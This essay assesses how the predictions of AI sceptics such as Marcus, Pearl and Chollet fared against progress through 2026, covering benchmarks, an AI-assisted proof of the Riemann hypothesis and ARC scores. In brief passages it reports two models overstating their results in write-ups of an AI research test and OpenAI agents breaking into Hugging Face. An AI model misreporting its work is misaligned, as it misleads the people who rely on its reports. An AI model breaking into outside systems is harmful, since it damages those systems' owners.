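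But much of what later mattered had already been published. In June 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design that large language models use. That same year, OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train a system on human judgements. In a lecture that November, LeCun described a missing ingredient with some accuracy. Vodrahalli records him as saying that animals and people learn mostly by observation, without labels, and that common sense is the ability to fill in the blanks. He wanted machines that predict what they can't see and check the prediction against what is there. He concluded that the next revolution would not come from supervised learning.

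Large language models learn in nearly this way. They predict the next word of a text and compare it with the real one, so nobody has to label anything. LeCun therefore named a principle behind the systems of the next decade while he thought general AI was decades off. But he didn't describe the route that companies took. His examples were mostly pictures and video, where the results were mixed. He thought one method of generating images worked amazingly well, but a network that predicted street scenes a few frames ahead showed pedestrians still crossing the road after they had stopped. He also thinks language models are a dead end, so he would not accept credit for them.

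LeCun also commented under Brooks's January 2018 post. He agreed with almost all of it but wanted to replace "deep learning" with "supervised learning" throughout. He wrote that steam engines had mostly gone but heat engines in general had not, and that deep learning was like the heat engine. This was a good forecast, because companies stopped relying so heavily on labelled examples but kept the many-layered networks and the method of adjusting their weights.

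The route was still easy to miss in 2022. In an essay that year, Russell, a leading expert who took general AI seriously, expected the field to move away from pure deep learning over the coming decade and back towards systems built on logic and probability. ChatGPT came out that November, and the approach he doubted took over the industry. The doubters who said they could see no path were therefore no more mistaken than a leading expert, but progress sped up anyway, as Yudkowsky had warned it could.

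People still disagree about how many breakthroughs there have been since 2017. One could count three, if the transformer, training on human judgements and the later use of reinforcement learning to improve reasoning all qualify, or none, if companies only scaled up the neural networks they already had. If experts can't agree on the number afterwards, estimates made beforehand of how many are missing deserve little trust.

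### What the proofs of 2026 add

Mathematics gives the strongest evidence that the missing ideas were fewer, or came faster, than the doubters thought. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof was part of a wider run of solved problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong analysis by djbinder (2026), ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and finds that 32 of the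 top 100 had been solved in the previous six months.

In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky warned against reading too much into such feats. He argued that when a machine first does something impressive, we learn partly about the machine and partly about the task, which may have been easier to do by narrow means than anyone realised. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly learned that chess didn't need general intelligence. AlphaGo impressed him more, because DeepMind had built it by applying fairly general techniques to Go.

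The mathematics results look more like AlphaGo than Deep Blue. Claude, which produced Anthropic's proof, also writes software and answers ordinary questions. The results also count against the idea that neural networks trained on text would never manage long chains of exact reasoning.

But in mathematics, unlike in most work, a computer can check the answer. A model can try thousands of approaches, and a proof checker will reject every wrong one. Training can also reward correct proofs without a person judging them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. They expect rapid progress to continue and call AI transformative, so their views differ greatly from those of the doubters of 2017. If they are right about the chasm, though,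 a machine could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still be some way from general AI, because much of the work people do can't be checked the way a proof can.

Inventing better ways to train AI is a particularly important test, since a machine that could do it might supply the missing breakthroughs itself. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

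## Gary Marcus's ten limits of deep learning

On 2 January 2018, Marcus published *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, which listed ten things that deep learning did badly and suggested where better techniques might come from. His list is easier to check than the bare claim that nobody knew the way to general AI, because people can see which of the weaknesses went away.

He had written in The New Yorker in 2012 that deep learning was "only part of the larger challenge of building intelligent machines". Five years later Marcus thought that many of his original doubts still stood. In plain words, the ten problems were:

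1. Deep learning needs enormous numbers of examples.
2. What it learns is shallow and carries over badly to new situations.
3. It has no natural way to handle structure inside structure, such as a clause within a sentence.
4. It struggles to draw conclusions that a text implies but doesn't state.
5. People can't see why a network gives the answer it gives.
6. Engineers have no good way to add what people already know, such as Newton's laws.
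7. It finds correlations but can't by itself tell causes from effects.
8. It works best if the world stays much the same.
9. Its answers are usually good, but nobody can fully trust them, because it is easy to fool.
10. It is hard to build dependable larger systems out of it.

Marcus could cite experiments for some of these limits, but he offered only examples for others. One example was Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of flu from people's searches. It did well at first, then missed the peak of the 2013 season. Researchers had also fooled image networks into mistaking a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle, and a parking sign covered in stickers for a well-stocked refrigerator.

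### Filling gaps and going beyond the examples

Marcus thought that many of the ten problems arose because networks are bad at extrapolation, which means handling cases outside the range of their training examples. They are good at interpolation, which means handling new cases that lie among those examples.

His example was an experiment he had run in 1997, in which he trained small networks to output the same number they were given. The networks received the numbers in binary, with one unit for each digit, so 7 switched on the units for 4, 2 and 1. He trained them only on even numbers. They then correctly copied some even numbers they had never seen, such as 6 and 14, but failed on every odd number, answering 14 when given 15, for example.

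Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the unit for the last digit was never on during training, and the network learned to leave it off. With the last digit off, 15 (1111) becomes 14 (1110). Adding units or layers made no difference.

The network's answer is defensible, though, because "copy the number" and "round down to an even number" fit the training examples equally well. People choose copying because they assume that every digit works the same way. The experiment therefore shows that a learner needs some such assumption to choose copying. It doesn't show whether engineers have to build the assumption in, as Marcus came to argue, or whether a network could learn it from broader experience.

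Marcus conceded that with infinite data and infinite computing power, there might be little need for any technique other than deep learning, but he objected that real data are always finite. How much this limits a network depends on how many of the questions people ask fall outside its training examples, and in 2018 nobody had trained a network on most of the text on the internet.

### The experiments

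To show how little data people need, Marcus invented the word "schmister" for a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. Anyone who reads that definition can say at once whether they have a schmister and work out that their parents probably don't. Marcus and his colleagues had also found in 1999 that seven-month-old babies could learn an abstract, language-like rule in two minutes from a few unlabelled examples. He wrote that deep learning had no way of learning an abstraction from a verbal definition and worked best with thousands or even billions of examples.

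Marcus's evidence on transfer came from Breakout, an Atari game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A DeepMind system played it very well. According to a widely shared video, after 240 minutes of training the system "realizes" that digging a tunnel through the wall is the best technique. Kansky and colleagues, at the company Vicarious, tested a later DeepMind system on slightly altered versions of the game. It failed when they changed the height of the paddle or put an extra wall in the middle of the screen. Marcus concluded that such systems had no concept of a wall or a paddle and had only learned what to do in particular situations. Vicarious's rival method handled many of the changes, but Marcus noted that it apparently couldn't learn as many different games.

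Lake and Baroni tested whether networks could recombine parts they had already learned. The networks had to translate simple commands into a series of actions, so that "walk twice" became two steps. A person who knows "walk twice" and learns what "jump" means will understand "jump twice" immediately. Recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and were the usual choice for language, did well when the test commands closely resembled the training ones. But Lake and Baroni wrote that these networks "fail spectacularly" when the task requires them to put known parts together systematically.

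Jia and Liang tested systems that answered questions about a passage by picking out words from it. One system correctly named John Elway as the winning quarterback in Super Bowl XXXIII. Jia and Liang then added a final, irrelevant sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean in an invented "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the system changed its answer to Jeff Dean. Across sixteen systems, similar sentences, which a reader who understood the passage would hardly have noticed, cut mean accuracy from 75 percent to 36 percent.

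These are good experiments, and they support Marcus's description of the systems of 2017. But each network had learned one narrow task from one set of data, so the results are weaker evidence of what a network might do after learning from a much wider range of material.

### What Marcus forecast, and what would refute it

Nine of the ten headings in the paper contain the words "thus far", so the limits mostly describe the deep learning of the time. To refute one, a critic would need to point to a network from that time that didn't have the weakness. Marcus makes his forecasts elsewhere in the paper.

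The paper's best-known claim is that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". Marcus quoted Chollet on diminishing returns in support, but he didn't say where the wall was or how anyone would know that the field had hit it. The natural reading is that progress would slow sharply within a few years unless researchers brought in something different. Deep networks instead made rapid progress for several years, which refutes that reading. Someone could still say that the wall lies further on, but the claim predicts little if the wall can be at any distance.

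Marcus also said that deep learning "must be supplemented by other techniques" to reach general AI. This claim has not been disproved, because nobody has yet built a general AI without them.

Marcus was right that deep learning was "not likely to disappear, nor should it". The forecast was safe, because it would have failed only if the field had abandoned the method, as it abandoned neural networks in the 1990s. People who remember Marcus as an enemy of deep learning tend to forget that he made it.

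Marcus thought LeCun's idea of learning by prediction, without labels, was useful, but wrote that he could "see no advance there towards open-ended inference, interpretability or debuggability". Large language models, which learn this way, are still hard to interpret and debug, so he was right on those two points. But he was wrong about inference, where learning by prediction brought the biggest advance of the following years.

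### The replies

The reaction was quick and mostly hostile. Synced's *Gary Marcus' Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018) reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former chair of the machine learning conference NIPS, responded the next day with at least ten tweets and called the article disappointing. Marcus had described deep learning as learning mappings from inputs to outputs, but Dietterich objected that it also learns representations. A translation network represents a sentence in memory and then produces one in the other language, and he said this worked better than anything older, rule-based AI had produced. He saw deep learning as a new style of programming whose reusable parts researchers were still discovering.

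Dietterich's reply doesn't address extrapolation, since a network can represent a sentence in memory and still fail on "jump twice". But it was a better guide to the next few years than the image of a wall. The transformer was one such reusable part, and it soon replaced the recurrent networks that Lake and Baroni had tested.

LeCun wrote that Dietterich was "exactly right". He suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning, and said that Marcus had made "exactly zero" valuable recommendations. The charge of confusion was a little unfair, because Marcus had written that deep learning and learning without labels were "not in logical opposition". But the distinction, which LeCun also drew in his comment on Brooks's post, mattered because several of the ten complaints were really about networks that learn one task from labelled examples.

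The remark about recommendations was too harsh on the paper. Marcus had suggested learning without labels, which was LeCun's own favourite idea. He had also suggested combining networks with systems that manipulate symbols, borrowing more from psychology, and setting harder tests, such as having a robot assemble IKEA shelves from the instructions. However, he had no working system for any of these, which matters a lot in engineering.

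Marcus later answered his critics in Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*, writing that he didn't hate deep learning, had used it in his own company and expected to use it again. He called it a terrific tool for some problems, particularly recognising things like syllables and objects, but "not a panacea". LeCun would have agreed with most of that. BigML's *Deep Learning Part 1 Not as Deep as You Think* (2019), a post on a machine learning company's blog, complained that the two men were often talking past each other. Its author thought that Marcus was either unaware of certain truths about machine learning or ignoring them, and that LeCun basically agreed with Marcus "in a way that's unsatisfying for Marcus".

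Other readers were more sympathetic. Tsimenidis (2020), in *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks*, worried that researchers were pursuing easy new applications and neglecting deep learning's weaknesses. Marcus had likewise said his largest fear was that the field would get stuck exploring one accessible but limited class of models.

### Which tests fell

Larger models dealt with the schmister problem fairly soon. In 2020 OpenAI gave GPT-3 definitions of made-up words and asked it to use each one in a sentence, and it usually did so sensibly. This was learning from a verbal definition, which Marcus had said deep learning had no mechanism for. But GPT-3 could do it only after training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so the need for data had moved from the individual task to the training that comes before it. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said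 that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which Marcus quoted approvingly.

In 2022, Google researchers gave an OpenAI model fourteen worked examples that showed it how to break a long command into shorter ones and solve those first. The model then got at least 99 percent of Lake and Baroni's commands right. Memorisation is unlikely to be the main explanation for the score, although the test had been public for years, because the same model got only 16 percent with ordinary step-by-step prompting.

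The problem of distraction by irrelevant text lasted longer. In 2024 researchers at Apple took school mathematics problems and added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. Performance fell in all the leading models they tried, by up to 65 percent. Those models are now two years old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but it shows that later systems still had the problem Jia and Liang had found.

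Transfer is harder to judge. The network that failed at altered Breakout had learned only Breakout, whereas a current language model can write software, answer questions about history and prove theorems. This breadth changed Etzioni's mind about general tools. Marcus, though, asked for something slightly different, a system that would be better at one shooting game after learning another with entirely different images and equipment. A model that has seen examples of nearly everything may rarely need to transfer anything, which would fit his remark about infinite data.

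### Which weaknesses remain

Of Marcus's complaints, the one about reliability has held up best. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tried to measure reliability in *Humanity's First Exam*, using 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the front mugs have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four, an original and three close variants, and the researchers checked whether a model could repeatedly answer all four correctly.

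The five best of the 18 models answered correctly on 96 to 98 percent of single tries. Each of the five could also produce a right answer at least once in every family, so they didn't lack the ability. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and all the variants, their average fell to 85.8 percent. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4 percent. Among weaker models, the gap between getting a family right once and getting it right every time reached 80 percentage points.

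Small error rates matter when a job has many steps. If a program is right 97 percent of the time at each step, makes its errors at random and never catches them, it will complete twenty steps without a mistake only 54 percent of the time (0.97 to the 20th power). Real systems can often check their work and try again, so this estimate is pessimistic.

The exam also makes models look worse than a random set of easy questions would, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four tries. A score of 96 percent on questions selected this way is impressive.

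Most of the weak spots have to do with seeing. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. Other tests from 2026 found the same weakness:

- *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) used 85 puzzles of the kind that make a person look back and forth across a picture, such as counting tangled loops. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved nine of them. Three people averaged 96.1 percent.
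- In *HumanSightBench* (2026), none of eight models solved 461 of the 2,876 visual questions in any of three runs, before the researchers added the newer GPT-6 Astra.
- *TuringSpace* (2026) traced 380 failures by three of the strongest models at interactive spatial puzzles. In 152 of them the model had misjudged size, distance or position. When a puzzle asked for glasses to be ranked by the water they held, for example, a model put the nearest glass first because it looked largest.

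The weakness varies. GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category of the real-image questions in *FlowBench* (2026), which are about how a scene changes when something moves. People still beat the basic models on simulated scenes. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions.

All this is awkward for Marcus as well as for his opponents. He was better at predicting that the systems would stay unreliable than at predicting where they would fail. In 2018 he thought that deep learning did perception well but would need help with abstract inference. Eight years later, the strongest networks can prove theorems but miscount mugs in images. He did expect some visual mistakes, such as a turtle being mistaken for a rifle, and naming an object is easier than working out how a dozen objects are arranged.

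Opacity has lasted too. Marcus complained in 2018 that nobody could see why a network gave a particular answer, so nobody knew when to trust it. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes mathematicians struggling to read Claude's proof, which runs to millions of lines of computer code. Alpöge estimated that a written version would be closer to 60,000 pages, and guessed that most of the proof was unnecessary. People can trust this proof without knowing how the network found it, because a computer has checked every step.

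### Whether tools count as supplements

The checking was done in Lean, which Marcus counts as evidence for his side. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026), he calls Lean a "special-purpose symbolic AI solving system" and points out that Claude also relied on a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had built over years. Language models also use calculators and run small programs in Python. Marcus argued in 2018 that such programs have the strength that networks lack, because a rule like "force equals mass times acceleration" works for any numbers, including ones nobody has tried.

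He has a point, because without something like Lean nobody could have confirmed a proof of that length in a day. But he had proposed that the network do the perceiving and the symbolic system do the inference. In the Riemann proof, Claude did much of the inference, with Alpöge's guidance, and Lean checked it. Human mathematicians also use Lean, and nobody concludes from this that they can't reason. Models can also do a good deal without Lean. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing their proofs in ordinary language.

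Search raises a similar difficulty, because AlphaGo combined neural networks with a conventional program that looked ahead through possible moves. If that counts as supplementing deep learning, the field's most famous success had met Marcus's condition almost two years before he published it, and his claim is true but adds little to what engineers were already doing. A stricter reading is that networks need a different kind of machinery inside them before they can reason reliably about abstractions. Mathematical results from the last two years count against that, though they don't settle the matter for work that no program can check.

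The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more examples*, part of an exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that two often confused questions are separate: whether networks work as human minds do, and whether enlarging them is the way to build better AI. An aeroplane, after all, flies without flapping its wings. Pinker saw challenges like Marcus's as scientific probes, and didn't think critics had to rest their whole case on them. This is a reasonable defence of the experiments, but it doesn't support the claim about reaching general AI, which is about engineering.

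### Marcus's own account of his record

Marcus thinks events have largely proved him right. In December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT came out, he made seven predictions about its successor, GPT-4. It would still make stupid errors, reason unreliably and invent facts. Other programs couldn't rely on its output. It wouldn't be a general AI, aligning it with human values would remain an unsolved problem, and models like it would be only part of the eventual solution. Marcus (2025), in *Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, reviewed the list and found that almost all of it still held, for GPT-4 and for every later model. He wrote that general AI is achievable but not coming soon, and that language models won't achieve it.

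Some of the seven predictions have held up well. Models still invent facts and make startling mistakes, and nobody has solved alignment. But most of the predictions include no error rate. A model that gets half of all easy questions wrong and one that gets 3 percent wrong both make "shake-your-head stupid errors", so the prediction can hardly fail and doesn't reflect improvement. The predictions about mathematics and about working with other programs have held up less well. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 had to operate a lot of other software competently to do it.

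In November 2026, Marcus (2026) put more weight on business in *The great Generative AI unraveling*. He recalled warning since 2023 that no company would keep a technical lead and that profits would be hard to find. He acknowledged "an argument that things are improving" in reliability, but thought the improvement might come too slowly to justify the trillions that investors were spending. This position is more modest and more plausible than the claim that the core problems never change.

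Nine days later he called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing". As far as he could tell, current AI could not have found it without Alpöge. He compared the proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess, a feat of brute force that didn't generalise to much else. He said he had predicted in 2024 that methods that depend on checking would help more in mathematics than elsewhere.

Yudkowsky drew nearly the opposite lesson. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that the methods should generalise to "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. He added that a week before the announcement forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035. He and Marcus agree that the methods worked because a proof can be checked, but disagree about how much else can be. The number of steaming mugs in a picture can be checked,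 so if Yudkowsky is right, companies should be able to train away most of the errors in *Humanity's First Exam* fairly soon. If new models keep failing on fresh questions of the same kind, that would be better evidence for Marcus than anything in his own scoring.

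## Judea Pearl on causation and François Chollet on generalisation

Marcus mostly described what the networks of 2018 got wrong, so researchers could address his criticisms one at a time by building better networks. Pearl and Chollet argued that more data and more layers would not be enough even in principle. Pearl based his argument on the mathematics of cause and effect, and Chollet based his on generalisation, which means performing well on cases that differ from the training examples.

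### Pearl's three levels

Two weeks after Marcus's paper, Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorted questions about the world into three levels:

- **Seeing**, written P(y|x), is the probability of y given that we observe x. A shop can tell from its records that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss.
- **Doing**, written P(y|do(x)), is the probability of y if we step in and make x happen. What would happen to sales if the shop doubled its prices?
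- **Imagining**, written P(y_x|x′,y′), is the probability that y would have happened under x, when in fact x′ and y′ happened. Would my headache have gone without the aspirin?

Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. The shop's old records can't settle the question about doubling prices, because prices may have risen in the past for reasons that also changed what customers wanted. Pearl called the three levels the ladder of causation in *The Book of Why*, written with the science writer Dana Mackenzie and published later in 2018.

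### One table, two answers

In a hypothetical survey, a researcher asks 600 people whether they take an evening walk, whether they are in good health, and whether they sleep well.

| | Walkers who sleep well | Non-walkers who sleep well |
|---|---|---|
| In good health | 225 of 250 | 45 of 50 |
| In poor health | 15 of 50 | 75 of 250 |
| Everyone | 240 of 300 (80%) | 120 of 300 (40%) |

Every number in the table fits two explanations. The first is that walking makes people healthy, and good health makes them sleep well. The second is that healthy people are more inclined to walk, and walking has no effect on health or sleep.

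If the whole town started walking, the two stories would have different results. In the first, five sixths of the town would be healthy, as the walkers are now, and 80 percent would sleep well. In the second, half the town would still be in poor health, so 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 30 = 60 percent would sleep well, the same as now. Asking six million people instead of 600 wouldn't show which story is true, because the percentages would be the same.

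The researcher could settle it with an experiment in which a coin toss decides who walks. She could also use knowledge from outside the table, for instance that nobody's health changed after they took up walking. Once someone supplies such an assumption, Pearl's methods turn it into a formula for the effect. For the second story, the formula is the sum, over both states of health, of P(sleep|walk, health) × P(health), which is the calculation that gave 60 percent. Pearl thought deep learning was excellent at estimating the parts of such a formula from limited data but couldn't determine which formula to use.

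Even the experiment leaves third-level questions open. Suppose 60 percent of people sleep well in both the group that walks and the group that doesn't. Walking might affect nobody, or it might help 40 percent of people and harm another 40 percent, while the remaining 20 percent sleep well regardless. For a person who walked and slept well, the chance that the walk made the difference is zero in the first case and two in three in the second.

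### From the theorem to a forecast

Pearl placed deep learning alongside textbook curve fitting on the bottom level of his causal hierarchy, because it optimises some property of the data it observes. He concluded that human-level AI "cannot emerge solely from model-blind learning machines" and needs both data and causal models, but he gave no date for its arrival.

The mathematics is right, but using it to make a forecast about AI also requires assuming that learning machines will only ever see passive records like the table above. Text also includes reports of drug trials, repair manuals and the statement that smoking causes cancer. People learned much of this by experimenting, so it is already information from the second level. A network that predicts the last line of a trial report is predicting the result of an intervention. Pearl accepted this in a 2023 interview with the magazine of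 the American Statistical Association, saying that the people who wrote the training text already had causal models of the world, so a language model can pick up what they knew without seeing the underlying data.

Pearl's barrier applied only to passive observation, and machines can also act. He had written in 2018 that children learn the effects of actions by playing with things, and that AI planners learn them by trying out the actions available to them. In 2023 researchers at DeepMind found that passive training could also prepare a system to learn about causes by acting later. They trained agents purely to imitate recordings of an expert who ran experiments. When the researchers then let the agents act, the agents ran their own experiments and used causal links that had never appeared in the recordings.

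Studies of causal reasoning in language models have had mixed results. Emre Kıcıman of Microsoft Research and his colleagues gave GPT-4 the names of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which one caused the other. It was right 97 percent of the time, 13 points better than the best earlier method. But anyone who knows that air gets colder with altitude can answer that example from the names alone, and the researchers found that the models had memorised part of the test.

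Zhijing Jin and her colleagues replaced the variables' names with letters, told models which variables were correlated, and asked whether a causal conclusion followed. Seventeen models did little better than chance. Extra training on such questions helped, but not when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the text. Both studies date from 2023, a long time ago in this field. In 2025 another team reported that models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek, trained to reason at length before answering, did much better on Jin's test.

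*The Book of Why* proposed a simpler test. A court orders an execution, the captain gives the signal, two soldiers fire and the prisoner dies. The question is whether the prisoner would be alive if the first soldier had not fired. He would not, because the second soldier would still have shot him. Language models can now answer such questions, but this is weak evidence of causal reasoning because their training data includes the book and many discussions of it.

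How well Pearl's forecast has held up depends on whether engineers have to supply the causal model. If he meant only that a human-level machine must contain one, he may well be right, and no evidence so far contradicts him. But he also wrote that the way past the obstacle was to equip learning machines with causal reasoning tools, which suggests that engineers would have to build them in. That is now much harder to believe, because models have learned a good deal of causal reasoning from text and practice.

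### Chollet's essays of 2017

In May 2017 Chollet published *The limitations of deep learning*, adapted from his textbook, on the Keras Blog. He based his argument on the geometry of what networks learn, comparing a network to someone flattening a crumpled ball of paper with many small movements. Each layer makes one such movement, and together the layers smoothly map points in one space, such as photographs, to points in another, such as labels.

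Deep learning works if the training examples densely cover the range of possible inputs, because a new case will then lie close to an old one. Chollet called this "local generalisation" and contrasted it with the "extreme generalisation" of people, who can handle situations unlike any they have met. A network learning to land a rocket on the moon might need millions of launches, whereas people needed only a few because they had worked out the physics.

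Chollet was more specific than most doubters about what he thought was out of reach. He wrote that even with millions of descriptions of software products, each paired with the code engineers had written for it, no network could be trained to produce working code from a new description. He thought networks would also fail at applying the scientific method, long-term planning and anything else that needs reasoning, "no matter how much data you throw at them".

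Chollet was wrong about this. Language models now routinely write software from descriptions, and one did much of the reasoning in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In his defence, he was writing about "current deep learning techniques", and a modern system is more than one smooth transformation. It produces text piece by piece, reads back what it has written, and can run programs and look at the results. Chollet had noted that a recurrent network was slightly less limited than other networks because it ran inside a loop. But the loop in a modern system still runs a many-layered network trained on a huge number of examples, and his phrase "no matter how much data" weakens that defence.

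In his companion essay on the Keras Blog, *The future of deep learning*, Chollet expected future systems to combine neural networks for intuition with program-like parts for reasoning, and to assemble new programs from a library of reusable pieces. He thought such a system might count as general AI, but he gave no date and called the idea of a robot apocalypse "pure fantasy".

Chollet correctly predicted a wave of interest in having machines write programs. But he thought that building networks with loops and other programming devices inside them would be "far more tractable and useful than directly generating source code", and generating source code is what worked. He also expected that backpropagation could not remain the main way to train models, but it still is.

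### The essay on intelligence explosion

In his November 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", Chollet rejected the idea that an AI slightly better than people at designing AI would design a better one, which would design a better one still, until machines far surpassed people. In a summary quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet argues that intelligence depends on a body, an environment, other people and a culture, and that the environment, not the brain, currently limits human intelligence. According to Mind Matters (2018), he expected intelligence to keep growing, but at a linear pace.

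Chollet wrote that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems.

Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that most of those possible problems have no pattern, whereas the real world has plenty. He used coin flips as an example. One rule always predicts heads with probability 73 percent, which is ideal for a coin with that bias and bad for most others. Another rule, due to Laplace, starts by treating every bias as equally likely and predicts heads with probability (M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails, the probability is 151 ÷ 227, or about 67 percent. Laplace's rule is more general than the first because its predictions gradually approach the bias of any coin. A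 person who notices that heads and tails are alternating is more general still.

Yudkowsky had the stronger argument in this exchange. Intelligence can be more or less general, and Chollet himself wrote two years later that general intelligence is a spectrum and is relative to some range of tasks.

Chollet's argument about the environment is stronger, because a machine that designs better machines still has to wait for chips and experiments. Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, which went from nothing to far beyond human level in three days by playing against itself. But Go is the easiest case for him, because a computer can simulate the game perfectly without waiting for the outside world. The dispute was over how fast AI would improve after reaching human level, so Chollet could have been right about that even if general AI had arrived the following year.

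### Why skill is not intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet turned his complaint about generalisation into a definition. He argued that developers can "buy" skill at any known task by building in knowledge of it or by supplying more training data. As a thought experiment, he described a program that does nothing but store situations, each with a good response, and look up the nearest match. With unlimited data, he argued, it could play any video game well, but nobody would call it intelligent.

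Chollet's real example was OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's 100-plus characters, and within days of its public release ordinary players had found ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill, the one that needed less experience is more intelligent. Chess shows why people confuse skill with intelligence. A person who plays well must have learned to, with a mind that could have learned many other things, but a chess program can play well without that ability.

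*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, supports the definition but questions whether efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence. That doubt seems right, since a doctor who learned slowly but now knows a great deal is still useful. Skill may be what matters in judging when machines can do people's jobs.

### An ARC puzzle

Chollet made 1,000 puzzles by hand to measure intelligence as he had defined it, and called them the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows an average of about three pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver gets a new first grid and has to produce the second.

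In a simplified version of one of Chollet's puzzles, a red shape and a blue shape sit some distance apart. In the first example, blue is below red, and red moves down three squares until they touch. A solver might guess that the rule is "move red down three squares". In the second example, blue is to the right, and red moves five squares to the right. That rules out the first guess and suggests a better one, "slide red towards blue until they touch". In the test grid, blue is above red, a position neither example showed. The solver must choose the size of the answer grid and the colour of every square. It gets three tries, and a single wrong square makes a try fail.

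Nobody tells the solver of Chollet's puzzles what counts as a shape, or that a red shape keeps its form as it moves. People already assume these things. Chollet listed the assumptions the puzzles rely on, which concern objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry, and tried to leave out anything people have to learn, such as language. He kept 200 puzzles secret so that developers couldn't prepare for them.

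Three people with high IQs solved every ARC puzzle between them, but Chollet wrote that ARC "cannot be meaningfully approached by current machine learning techniques", including deep learning. Each puzzle has its own rule, and three examples fall far short of the dense coverage he thought neural networks needed. He suggested searching for short programs that reproduce the examples, and the winner of the first public contest, in 2020, did roughly that.

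### The scores

Chollet's claim held up very well for almost five years. GPT-3 scored zero in 2020, and GPT-4o scored about 5 percent in 2024 despite an enormous increase in scale. Scores then rose quickly, and ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, released harder versions in 2025 and 2026.

| Test | Date | System | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Winner of the first contest | about 20% | |
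| | June 2024 | Ryan Greenblatt's program search with a language model | 43.0% | $40,000 in total |
| | December 2024 | Jeremy Berman's program search with a language model | 53.6% | $2,900 in total |
| | December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 (preview) | about 88% | about $4,500 per task |
| | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | about $12 per task |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | Winner of the yearly contest | 24.03% | $0.20 per task |
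| | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | about $16 per task |
| | December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen, winner of the yearly contest | 91.25% | |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best model at launch | 0.51% | |
| | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | $26,000 in total |
| | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The two program-search entries come from ARC Prize's list of outside submissions, copied in *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, gives the 2025 contest result. Faisal (2026) reports the December 2026 scores in *ARC Prize 2026*.

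Costs have fallen sharply as scores have risen. A year after o3, GPT-5.2 Pro slightly beat its score on ARC-AGI-1 for less than one three-hundredth of the price. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results, finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

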